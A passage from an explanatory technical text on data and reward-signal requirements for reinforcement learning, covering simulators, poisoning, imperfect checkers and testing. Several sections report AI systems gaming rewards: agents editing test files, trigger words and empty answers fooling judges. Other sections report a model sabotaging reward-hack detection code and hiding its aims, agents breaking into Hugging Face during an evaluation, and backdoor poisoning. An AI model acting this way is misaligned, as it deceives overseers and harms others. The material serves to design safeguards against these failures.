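| Both | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Random choices | 28.2% | 10.7% |

The random data contained 7.7 times as many distinct state-action pairs as the data from simple rules. Across these and some additional data sets, higher coverage was associated with better policies (the rank correlation between coverage and excess time was −0.946), while trajectory quality was not significantly related to policy performance. The policy could do better than the schedules in its training data because it combined good decisions from different poor schedules.

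Random data outperformed the genetic algorithm's data by only 2.4 percentage points, and the genetic algorithm's result had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. On the smallest problems, all four sources gave almost the same result, between 11.6% and 11.9%. The safer conclusion is that poor schedules did no harm here as long as they were varied.

Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute this to two features of scheduling. Every decision earns a reward that reflects its exact effect on the finishing time, and every schedule, good or bad, has the same number of decisions. When they gave each recorded schedule a 10% chance of ending at every step, the policy trained on random data became the worst of the four, at 39.1%, compared with 27.4% for simple rules. Random data also lost their advantage when the rewards were less exact or came only at the end. The delivery vehicle's episodes end early when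 it crashes, so random driving might not be good training data for it.

In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), offline reinforcement learning tended to do better than imitation when much of the robot data was poor, because it can give less weight to bad actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production logs from communication networks as safe but conservative, and warns that a policy trained on them may exploit artefacts of old operating procedures. For example, if operators always reduced traffic before maintenance, a learner might treat low traffic as a cause of outages.

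### From simulation to the real system

Small errors in a simulator can add up. Suppose a vehicle's wheels are 20 centimetres apart and the simulator treats them as identical, but on the real vehicle the right wheel spins 2% faster. At 1 metre per second, the vehicle turns by almost 6 degrees per second when it should go straight. Without correction, it would be about 1.2 metres off course after 5 metres. The range sensors let it correct most of this error, but possibly too late if it is already beside the obstacle.

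A requirement on simulator fidelity should therefore name the quantities that must match, the tolerance, the conditions and the real measurements for comparison. "The simulator shall be realistic" is too vague. Ashmore and colleagues expect evidence that synthetic data represent the real world, but they list it as an open challenge to show that the data do not merely reflect the peculiarities of one simulation.

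Training makes this harder because it moves the policy towards whatever earns reward, including behaviour that exploits errors in the simulator. Suppose the simulated wheels grip too well in 1% of situations. If the extra grip earns more reward, the trained vehicle might spend 30% of its time in those situations. A fidelity check on randomly chosen situations would then understate the problem, so the team should repeat the check on trajectories from the trained policy.

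Domain randomisation makes a policy less dependent on one exact simulator. For each episode, developers draw properties such as friction, load and sensor delay at random from chosen ranges, so the policy learns to cope with varied conditions. The policy is more likely to work if the real values lie inside those ranges. But the method covers only the properties someone thought to vary, and it produces few extreme combinations. With three independent properties, an average of one episode in 1,000 has all three in their worst tenth, so 500 episodes would more likely than not include none. Very wide ranges can also make the policy too cautious under normal conditions.

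### A drone that needed training in wind

A case from a US Army-funded project shows how a hazard analysis can lead to a data requirement. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2025) presents a procedure that runs from requirements through training and evaluation to use. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) describes the procedure's hazard analysis in more detail. The analysis adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that treats accidents as failures of control and looks for actions that are missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration.

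Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. After it had trained for 20 million steps, the analysts divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They tested obstacle avoidance in 20 episodes per condition. Their procedure includes domain randomisation in the initial training, but the analysts concluded that this drone had experienced too little environmental disturbance.

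| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In the recorded flights, the drone often steered too weakly or too strongly in the wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the existing policy should fly only in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second and around obstacles of the size used in its training. For wider use, they concluded, it needed extra training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. The 2025 presentation reports that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%.

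Senczyszyn and colleagues do not report the number of trials behind the 95%. If both figures come from 20 episodes, they correspond to 11 and 19 successes, with 95% Wilson intervals of about 34% to 74% and 76% to 99%. In that case, the improvement is very probably real, but its size is uncertain. Wind in the training may not have caused all of the improvement, since the additional training steps and the new penalty may have contributed. Training a second copy for the same number of extra steps without wind would separate the effects.

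The two accounts also differ on wind strength and on whether the drone kept its minimum distance from the obstacle. The presentation labels the 55% result "heavy wind", while the 2026 paper gives 55% for medium wind and 40% for heavy wind, so the improvement probably applies to wind of 9 metres per second, not 18. According to the presentation, the drone kept its minimum distance in the test without wind. According to the paper, it broke the limit in that test but still counted as successful every time. A requirement to train in wind should state the wind speeds in metres per second, and the success criterion should include the minimum distance.

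All the tests took place in simulation, so the case shows that the team closed a gap in the training conditions, but not how well the simulated wind matches gusts between real trees.

### Provenance and poisoning

Provenance is the history of where data came from, who changed them and how. Banks and Ashmore say that confidence in data depends partly on their source, control, auditability and amount of processing. A reinforcement learning team has to record more than the origin of a file, because the same simulator produces different experience when the policy or reward changes. A suitable requirement is: "Each episode in the training log shall identify the random seed and the versions of the simulator, reward and policy that produced it." For a language model, the history also includes the preference labels or checker results used as rewards.

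An attacker may poison training data to plant a backdoor, which makes the system behave normally until a particular input appears and then do what the attacker wants. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include that input, and in 2019 Ashmore and colleagues described detecting backdoors as an open problem. They recommend using data from trustworthy sources, with strong guarantees that nobody has altered it in transit.

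Poor coverage makes the data easier to poison. In the hospital example, 10 records out of a million determine the estimated value of a dose that the new policy would use in a tenth of its decisions. An attacker who changed those 10 records, 0.001% of the data, could reverse the recommendation. An auditor who checked 1,000 records at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of them.

A requirement against poisoning can start by restricting who supplies the data: "Only named sources shall supply training data, and the team shall verify a digital signature on every file before use." A signature shows that a file has not changed since the source signed it, but the file may already have been poisoned by then. A second requirement can limit the damage from a dishonest source: "No single source shall supply more than 20% of the records for any action that the policy recommends." The same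 rules should cover the simulator and the reward code, since someone who can alter either can corrupt every episode without changing a stored record.

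## The quality of the reward signal: human judgements and automatic checkers

Rewards can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. The delivery vehicle's simulator calculates the reward from exact positions, but a language model's reward depends on a judgement of its answer. The judge may be a person, a second model that predicts people's judgements, or a checking program, and all three make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a set of human judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions.

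### How comparisons become a reward model

To turn people's choices between pairs of answers into rewards, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer $i$ has a hidden quality $R_i$, and a rater prefers it to answer $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ describes how noisy the raters are. If one answer is better by 1, raters prefer it 73% of the time when $\tau = 1$ and 58% of the time when $\tau = 3$. The reward model is a network that gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the network until the scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

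Raters' careless mistakes mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias they share does not. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. With $\tau = 1$, the reward model learns to score the longer answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Ten times as many comparisons from the same raters would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

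Disagreement between raters causes a different problem, because the model gives each answer only one score. If half the raters want a brief answer and half a detailed one, both answers get the same score, as they would if every rater were indifferent. If 70% want the detailed answer, it scores 0.85 higher, and a policy that maximises the score will give detailed answers to the other 30% as well. Developers who keep each rater's choices, not just the totals, can at least tell disagreement from indifference.

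### Optimising hard against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains for a long time against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the policies' scores from the gold model.

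The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the original model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At $e$ times that distance, or about 2.7 times, the whole gain has gone.

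Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data and larger reward models both helped. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization in those methods.

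More recent work asks how far a given amount of preference data allows a policy to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the true gain over the original policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality between answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise the ceiling. More comparisons raise the ceiling slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million increases the logarithm from 9.9 to 14.5 and the ceiling by about 21%.

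In the experiments, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it also held with noisy labels. But the theory assumes that noise is independent from one comparison to the next, so the result does not cover a bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for long answers.

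### Checkers for mathematics, code and agents

Automatic checkers avoid human inconsistency but have their own faults. In mathematics, checkers that use fixed rules to compare the final answer with a reference rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one in an unexpected format. Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the checker's settings. One audit tested four set-ups of common checkers on a list of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference, such as 0.5 for 1/2. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

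Checkers for code tend to accept some incorrect programs, because their tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A program that handles positive numbers correctly but crashes on negative ones will pass if no test includes a negative number. Tests can also reject correct programs. When language models wrote tests to repair weak ones, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected a solution known to be correct.

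An agent works on a computer, so it may be able to tamper with the checker itself, for instance by editing the test files. In one study of script-based graders for agent tasks, 13 leading models exploited the graders at rates between 0% and 22.3%. Even a formal proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem.

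When no rule or test is available, developers often use another language model as the judge. Some judges have approved an answer that consisted only of a colon. Llama-3-70B, an older judge, approved answers consisting only of a single symbol or a stock opening 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o approved them 14.6% of the time.

### What random errors do

Let $p$ now be the share of a policy's answers that are correct. Let $a$ be the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that earn the reward, and $b$ the false-rejection rate, the share of correct answers that do not. The policy can earn a reward by being right and having the checker recognise it, with probability $p(1-b)$, or by being wrong and having the checker accept it, with probability $(1-p)a$. The expected reward is the sum:

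$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1 - a - b)\,p$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, this is $0.1 + 0.7p$. A policy that is right 40% of the time earns 0.38 and one that is right 60% of the time earns 0.52, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14. Many algorithms for language models compare each answer with the average of several answers to the same question, so the constant $a$ cancels and only the factor $1 - a - b$ matters. If this factor is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

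A developer can compensate for a weaker reward signal by scoring more answers. If a checker misjudges 30% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, the measured difference in accuracy between two policies shrinks to 0.4 times its true size. Telling the policies apart then takes about six times as many answers ($1/0.4^2$) as with a perfect checker.

The table applies the factor to error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected. Only the first two rows use the same test, MATH-500, which has 500 competition-style problems.

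| Checker | False acceptance | False rejection | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

A developer who knows the error rates can also correct the reward. Replacing each reward $r$ with $(r - a)/(1 - a - b)$ restores its average to $p$. In the example above, an accepted answer then earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an unbiased correction of this kind and a second one that needs only the false-rejection rate. The second was more stable under heavy noise, which makes sense because the first divides by $1 - a - b$, and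 dividing by a number close to zero magnifies every fluctuation.

Experiments mostly support the prediction that random errors slow learning without reversing it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although the formula predicts slower learning at that rate. Slower learning can also leave a model permanently worse if the training budget is fixed.

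### How a policy finds a loophole

The formula holds throughout training, but $a$ stays constant only if the errors do not depend on the policy's behaviour. Suppose a hypothetical coding model solves 40% of its tasks when it attempts them honestly. The checker judges honest attempts perfectly, but a command that ends the test run early earns the reward 95% of the time and solves nothing. If the model uses this command in a fraction $q$ of its answers, its real success rate is $0.4(1-q)$ and its average reward is $0.4(1-q) + 0.95q$.

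| Answers that use the command | Average reward | Real success | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16% |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.36 | 15% |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.20 | 59% |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0 | 95% |

At the start, an auditor who examined 300 wrong answers would more likely than not find none that the checker had accepted. But the command earns an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.40 for an honest attempt, so every update that includes the command makes it more common. Training cannot make random errors more common in this way, because no particular behaviour triggers them.

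Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how checker errors affect training by planting errors in a perfect checker for long sums with decimals. Two small models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with the perfect checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed their final accuracy. When the checker accepted every answer that contained the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it, and their real accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they began to write code that they could not run, made up its output, and ended with almost no correct answers.

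Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model already produces the trigger and whether answers that contain it tend to be better or worse than average. A checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of the harm it did. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low held the models back. One that accepted errors on only one side made fewer mistakes at the start but did more harm, probably because it pushed every answer in the same direction.

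Wrongful rejections were less dangerous, even in an extreme case. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model switched to Chinese. The other padded its answers with repeated English words, which caused errors in the program that detected the language.

These errors were planted, and the task was simple, but ordinary judges have produced similar results. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's answers ended up as just the words "Thought Process:", because the judge accepted them. In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

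### Gains from random rewards

A reward assigned by coin toss has $a = b = 0.5$, so the factor is zero and the model should learn nothing. However, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specialises in mathematics, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The first version of the paper also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 points from rewarding the format alone. Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing.

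Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. With a limit of 20%, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.85 is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can affect such a token, so random updates tend to make likely tokens even likelier. In this model, that increased the share of answers that used a helpful habit, reasoning in code without running it, from 65% to over 90%.

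Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggested instead that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's rate of exact completion fell to zero.

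Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. They also found that part of the original gain came from the model adapting to the prompt's format, since the untrained model scored much higher without the standard chat template.

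The evidence for memorisation is strong, but the uncontaminated test also differed in other ways. It used only arithmetic, and its "correct" reward gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen's, but the model could still have memorised the test problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), models trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, which suggests that such training can bring out an existing skill even when there is no problem to remember.

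The dispute is therefore still open, but under both explanations the gains from random rewards come from what the model had already learned. Anyone who claims that a new reward teaches reasoning should repeat the training with random rewards and subtract the resulting gain from the one they report.

### Measuring what the training achieved

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend this criticism to the whole field in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They argue that training with automatic checkers works, but that many reported gains in reasoning are provisional because three other effects may explain part of them.

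The first is an unequal number of attempts. A model solves more problems when it gets several attempts and only one has to succeed, so giving the trained model five attempts and the original model one would make the training look effective even if it had changed nothing.

The reward itself can also encourage guessing. If a checker gives zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", a guess with a 5% chance of success earns more on average than an honest refusal. In one test of factual knowledge, a standard 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Another version, which learned from examples of reasoning without reinforcement learning, left only 76 unanswered, so the checker's reward cannot be the sole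 cause. Giving a refusal a reward of 0.3 would make guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 30%.

The third effect is contaminated test problems, and Tu and colleagues found the same signs of memorisation in other Qwen models. They also retested several published models under standard conditions. Eight of 14 published scores were higher than the retest and six were lower, with the published scores about 2 points higher on average. The largest gap was on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where the published score was 46.7% and the retest score was 30.9%. Because the differences went in both directions, they suggest unreliable measurement more than consistent exaggeration, and Tu and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence of how sensitive the scores are.

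They propose a minimum standard for such claims. Both models should get the same number of attempts, with at least three random seeds. Researchers should report refusals and how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a language model judges the answers, researchers should rescore them with differently worded instructions. At least one test set should show no sign of memorisation.

### Effects beyond the task

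A model that learns to exploit its checker may also begin to misbehave outside the tasks it was trained on. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments from the company's own training that were known to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, such as by cooperating with malicious users and hiding its aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

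Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but much of its misbehaviour in agent tasks remained. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated but mostly did not misbehave elsewhere. The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose weak environments, so the study shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

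Cheating can also pass from one model to another. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that first learned from another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to do so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

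### Requirements on the reward signal

A team can write requirements for a checker just as it does for a sensor. The numbers below are invented.

**Audited error rates.** "Before training and after every 200 steps, reviewers shall examine 300 accepted and 300 rejected answers from the current policy. If more than 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, training shall stop." The answers have to come from the current policy because error rates change as it learns. In the invented coding case, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 0.2% at the start to 21% once a tenth of all answers use the command. For human preferences, the equivalent is to give some pairs of answers to several raters, report how often they agree, and include pairs of equal quality that differ only in length.

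**Adversarial review.** "Before training, a reviewer who did not write the checker shall spend two days trying to earn rewards with empty, constant and deliberately wrong answers, and by changing the test files. The team shall fix every successful method and repeat the review." Repeating the review matters because fixing known tricks may not stop new ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained judges to resist known tricks, which prevented the collapses they had seen, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Fixing the environment can be cheap. In another study, an automated procedure repaired nine of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

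**Held-out graders.** "A second grader, whose scores never serve as rewards, shall score 500 answers after every 200 steps. If the average reward exceeds its average score by more than 5 percentage points, training shall stop." In the coding case, this would stop training before the command reached 10% of answers, where the gap is already 9.5 points. The second grader must not share the first one's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth only about two independent votes. A different kind of check, such as human review or a separate set of tests, is therefore preferable to a second judge of the same type.

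**Versioned environments.** "Besides the version of the reward, the training log shall record the checker's settings and the versions of its tests and reference answers. The policy shall have no permission to change any of them. After any change, the team shall rescore a fixed set of 1,000 answers and explain every difference." The log includes the settings because two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent answers in the audit of mathematics checkers.

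## Test data: independence, rare failures and faulty tests

Developers often use the same checkers to supply rewards and to grade the finished policy, so one faulty checker can spoil both the training and the decision to release the system. The grading rule is one of four parts of a policy's test data, along with the scenarios, the starting states and any disturbances. For the delivery vehicle, the scenario is the area with its obstacle and unsafe zones, a starting state is one placement of the objects, and the grading rule defines what counts as an arrival, a collision or a step in a zone. The published test plans include no disturbances.

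Test data have to meet four requirements, and each can fail separately.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Neither the developers nor the training had access to the test | The team adjusts the policy until it passes |
| Coverage | The scenarios span the operating domain | Every trial takes place on a dry floor |
| Enough trials | The number of trials supports the claim | A team cites 100 clean missions as proof of one failure in a million |
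| Correct scoring | Good behaviour passes and bad behaviour fails | The scorer records a crash beside the goal as an arrival |

### The vehicle's withheld tests

Imrie and colleagues have a separate verification team run the final tests, and the developers cannot see that team's plan while they build the vehicle. The team tries to find out whether and when the policy fails. The vehicle reached its destination in 60.8% of the team's 500 random trials and in 57.6% of the 250 that started near the obstacle.

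Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle cannot satisfy SR1 or SR2 when it starts near the obstacle, but 250 trials are too few to support this for SR1. The 95% interval around the observed arrival rate of 57.6% runs from about 51.5% to 63.7%, so the true rate could be above or below the 60% threshold. The difference of 3.2 percentage points between the two groups is also smaller than its standard error of 3.8, so the trials do not establish that starting near the obstacle makes arrival less likely. If the true rate there is 57.6%, the team would need about 2,600 trials for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 60%. SR3 is also unresolved, because the vehicle collided in 7.6% of the targeted trials but the interval reaches 10.9%, just above the 10% limit.

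The evidence on unsafe zones is stronger. The vehicle spent an average of 23.48 steps in the zones in the targeted trials and 15.51 in the random ones. The published results don't include the spread between missions, but the standard deviation would have to exceed about 52 steps for a gap this large to be ordinary chance. That would happen if one mission in ten spent about 170 steps in the zones and the others spent none, which seems extreme. The vehicle therefore very probably does worse beside the obstacle. It is less certain that its true average there exceeds 20 steps, because a standard deviation of 28 would be enough for chance to explain that result. A third of missions with 60 steps each and the rest with none would produce that spread.

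The random trials could hardly have revealed this weakness. The estimate for the training episodes suggests that only about nine of the 500 trials started that close to the obstacle. Eight extra steps in each of those nine would raise the overall average by 0.14 steps.

SR2 does not say whether its limit applies to the average over all missions or to each type of start. If it applies to the average, the weakness causes the vehicle to violate SR2 only when more than about 56% of missions start near the obstacle. If it applies to each type of start, the vehicle probably violates SR2 already. A test requirement should therefore list the situations that the system must pass separately.

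A withheld test also stays independent only until the developers learn the result. If they then add more starts near the obstacle and retrain, the same 250 trials become a development test, and a version can pass by luck, just as the best of several candidates can. Even if the true arrival rate near the obstacle stays at 57% through ten rounds of retraining, there is an almost 90% chance that at least one version will reach 60% on the test. The version that passes therefore needs a second set of trials.

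### How many clean trials a claim needs

Random trials become expensive when a requirement allows very few failures. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ after a clean record is the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

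Under the rule of three, n trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. A bound of 1% therefore needs 300 clean trials, and a bound of one in a million needs three million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

The rule applies to each situation separately. To show a failure rate below 1% for each of the 27 combinations of distances and zones in the vehicle's completeness requirement, a team would need 300 clean trials of each, or 8,100 in all. The trials must also differ. If a policy and its simulator are deterministic, three million clean results from running 1,000 layouts 3,000 times each count as only 1,000 trials, so the bound is 0.3%. If the scorer detects only half of all failures, a clean record bounds the true rate at 6/n.

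American roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. In a classic 2016 calculation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND found that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate with 95% confidence that they do at least as well. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, quotes the report's example of a fleet of 100 cars, which would need about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

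Even then, a good car could easily fail the test. A car as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times safer has a 74% chance. Injuries are easier to study because they are more frequent. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires only 3.9 million miles without one, but a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate.

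Safety engineers still disagree about the calculation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange from December 2025, Phil Koopman calls the RAND paper dated because later work has explored the limits of such calculations. Another participant defends the paper's conclusion that test driving cannot show, with reasonable confidence, that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The two positions are compatible, because many of the limits make the evidence from driving weaker than the calculation suggests.

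One such limit is that the software changes during the test. In a report for the UK's defence research laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out that all the miles used to support a reliability claim must come from the same version. For systems that use machine learning, they doubt that miles from earlier versions can support a claim about a new one, because nobody can explain how an update changed the system's behaviour.

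They also show why existing road data are a poor substitute for a planned test. California requires companies to report each time the automation or a safety driver ends automatic driving. The lowest rate for any company fell from 195 events per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. But the companies did not record road types, and motorways produce fewer events than busy city streets. Drivers may also step in less as they come to trust the car, and some companies leave out interventions they consider unnecessary. The fall could therefore reflect safer software, easier roads, more trusting drivers or different reporting.

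Bloomfield and colleagues describe a way to need fewer miles, conservative Bayesian inference. The team starts with a limited belief, such as "the failure rate is below $g$ with probability $\theta$", and assumes the least favourable distribution that fits it. To claim a failure rate of at most $p$, where $g$ is smaller than $p$, the least favourable case puts probability $\theta$ at exactly $g$ and the rest just above $p$. For 95% confidence after $n$ clean trials, the team then needs

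$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\, e^{(p-g)n} \ge 19$$

Suppose the claimed failure rate is one in a million and $g$ is one in ten million. If the team is already 90% sure that the rate is below $g$, 830,000 clean trials are enough. If it is 10% sure, it needs 5.7 million, more than the rule of three requires. The method saves trials only when other evidence justifies the initial confidence, so a reviewer has to examine that evidence as closely as the trials.

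### Searching for rare failures in simulation

In simulation, a team can create dangerous situations more often than they occur in use. With *importance sampling*, the team samples dangerous conditions more often, then weights each failure by how likely its conditions are in reality compared with the simulation. Researchers weight old hospital records in a similar way to judge a new dosing policy.

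Suppose a violent gust hits a drone on one flight in 10,000 and causes a crash one time in ten, so the true crash rate is one in 100,000. If the team simulates a gust in half of its runs, each crash in a gust gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 runs the team would expect about 50 crashes, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000, with a relative standard error of about 14%. Ordinary random sampling would need over five million runs for the same precision.

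The saving of more than 5,000-fold depends on knowing which conditions cause crashes. If the drone also crashes in calm weather once in 100,000 flights, the true crash rate is twice as high. The 500 calm runs would almost certainly contain no such crash, so the team would report half the true rate with a misleadingly small standard error. If it simulated only gusts, it could never detect the calm-weather crashes. The result also depends on the assumed frequency of gusts. If gusts are ten times as common as the team assumed, they will cause ten times as many crashes.

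A team that does not know which conditions are dangerous can search for them. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning to do this. A second learner controls the disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles, and tries to make the system fail. Almost any car will crash if another driver swerves into it at the last moment, so the learner has to find the most likely failure. Among all sequences of disturbances $x_t$ that end in failure, it looks for the one that maximises

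$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

which is the logarithm of the sequence's probability, given the simulator's successive states $s_t$. The simulator can be a black box. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, it only has to accept the disturbances and return their likelihood and whether a failure has occurred.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes the networks for unmanned aircraft. They searched for the most likely near-collisions in encounters between two and three aircraft and reported the results to the development team. They also used a second version of the method to search for encounters in which ACAS X fails but the older system, TCAS, does not. A developer can use this version to find cases where a retrained policy fails but its predecessor did not, even if average performance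 has improved.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to cars. It found that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than the tree search used before and discovered failures that were more likely to occur. It also lists a tighter definition of failure as future work. For example, if any contact counts as a collision, the learner can earn reward by moving a pedestrian into the side of a stationary car.

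This method would need changes to work for the delivery vehicle. In the published scenario, every placement of the objects is equally likely, so there is no most likely layout to find. The team could add sensor noise with known probabilities, or ignore likelihood and look for as many different failures as possible.

*Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) takes the latter approach with an evolutionary algorithm called STARLA. STARLA starts with a population of episodes, uses a machine-learning model to estimate which are close to a failure, and recombines parts of them into new candidates. It groups similar states to keep the search manageable. A combined episode may be impossible in the real environment, so the tester has to run the final candidates again. Zolfagharian compared STARLA with random testing on two standard control problems,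 balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, and reported that it was effective within a limited simulation budget.

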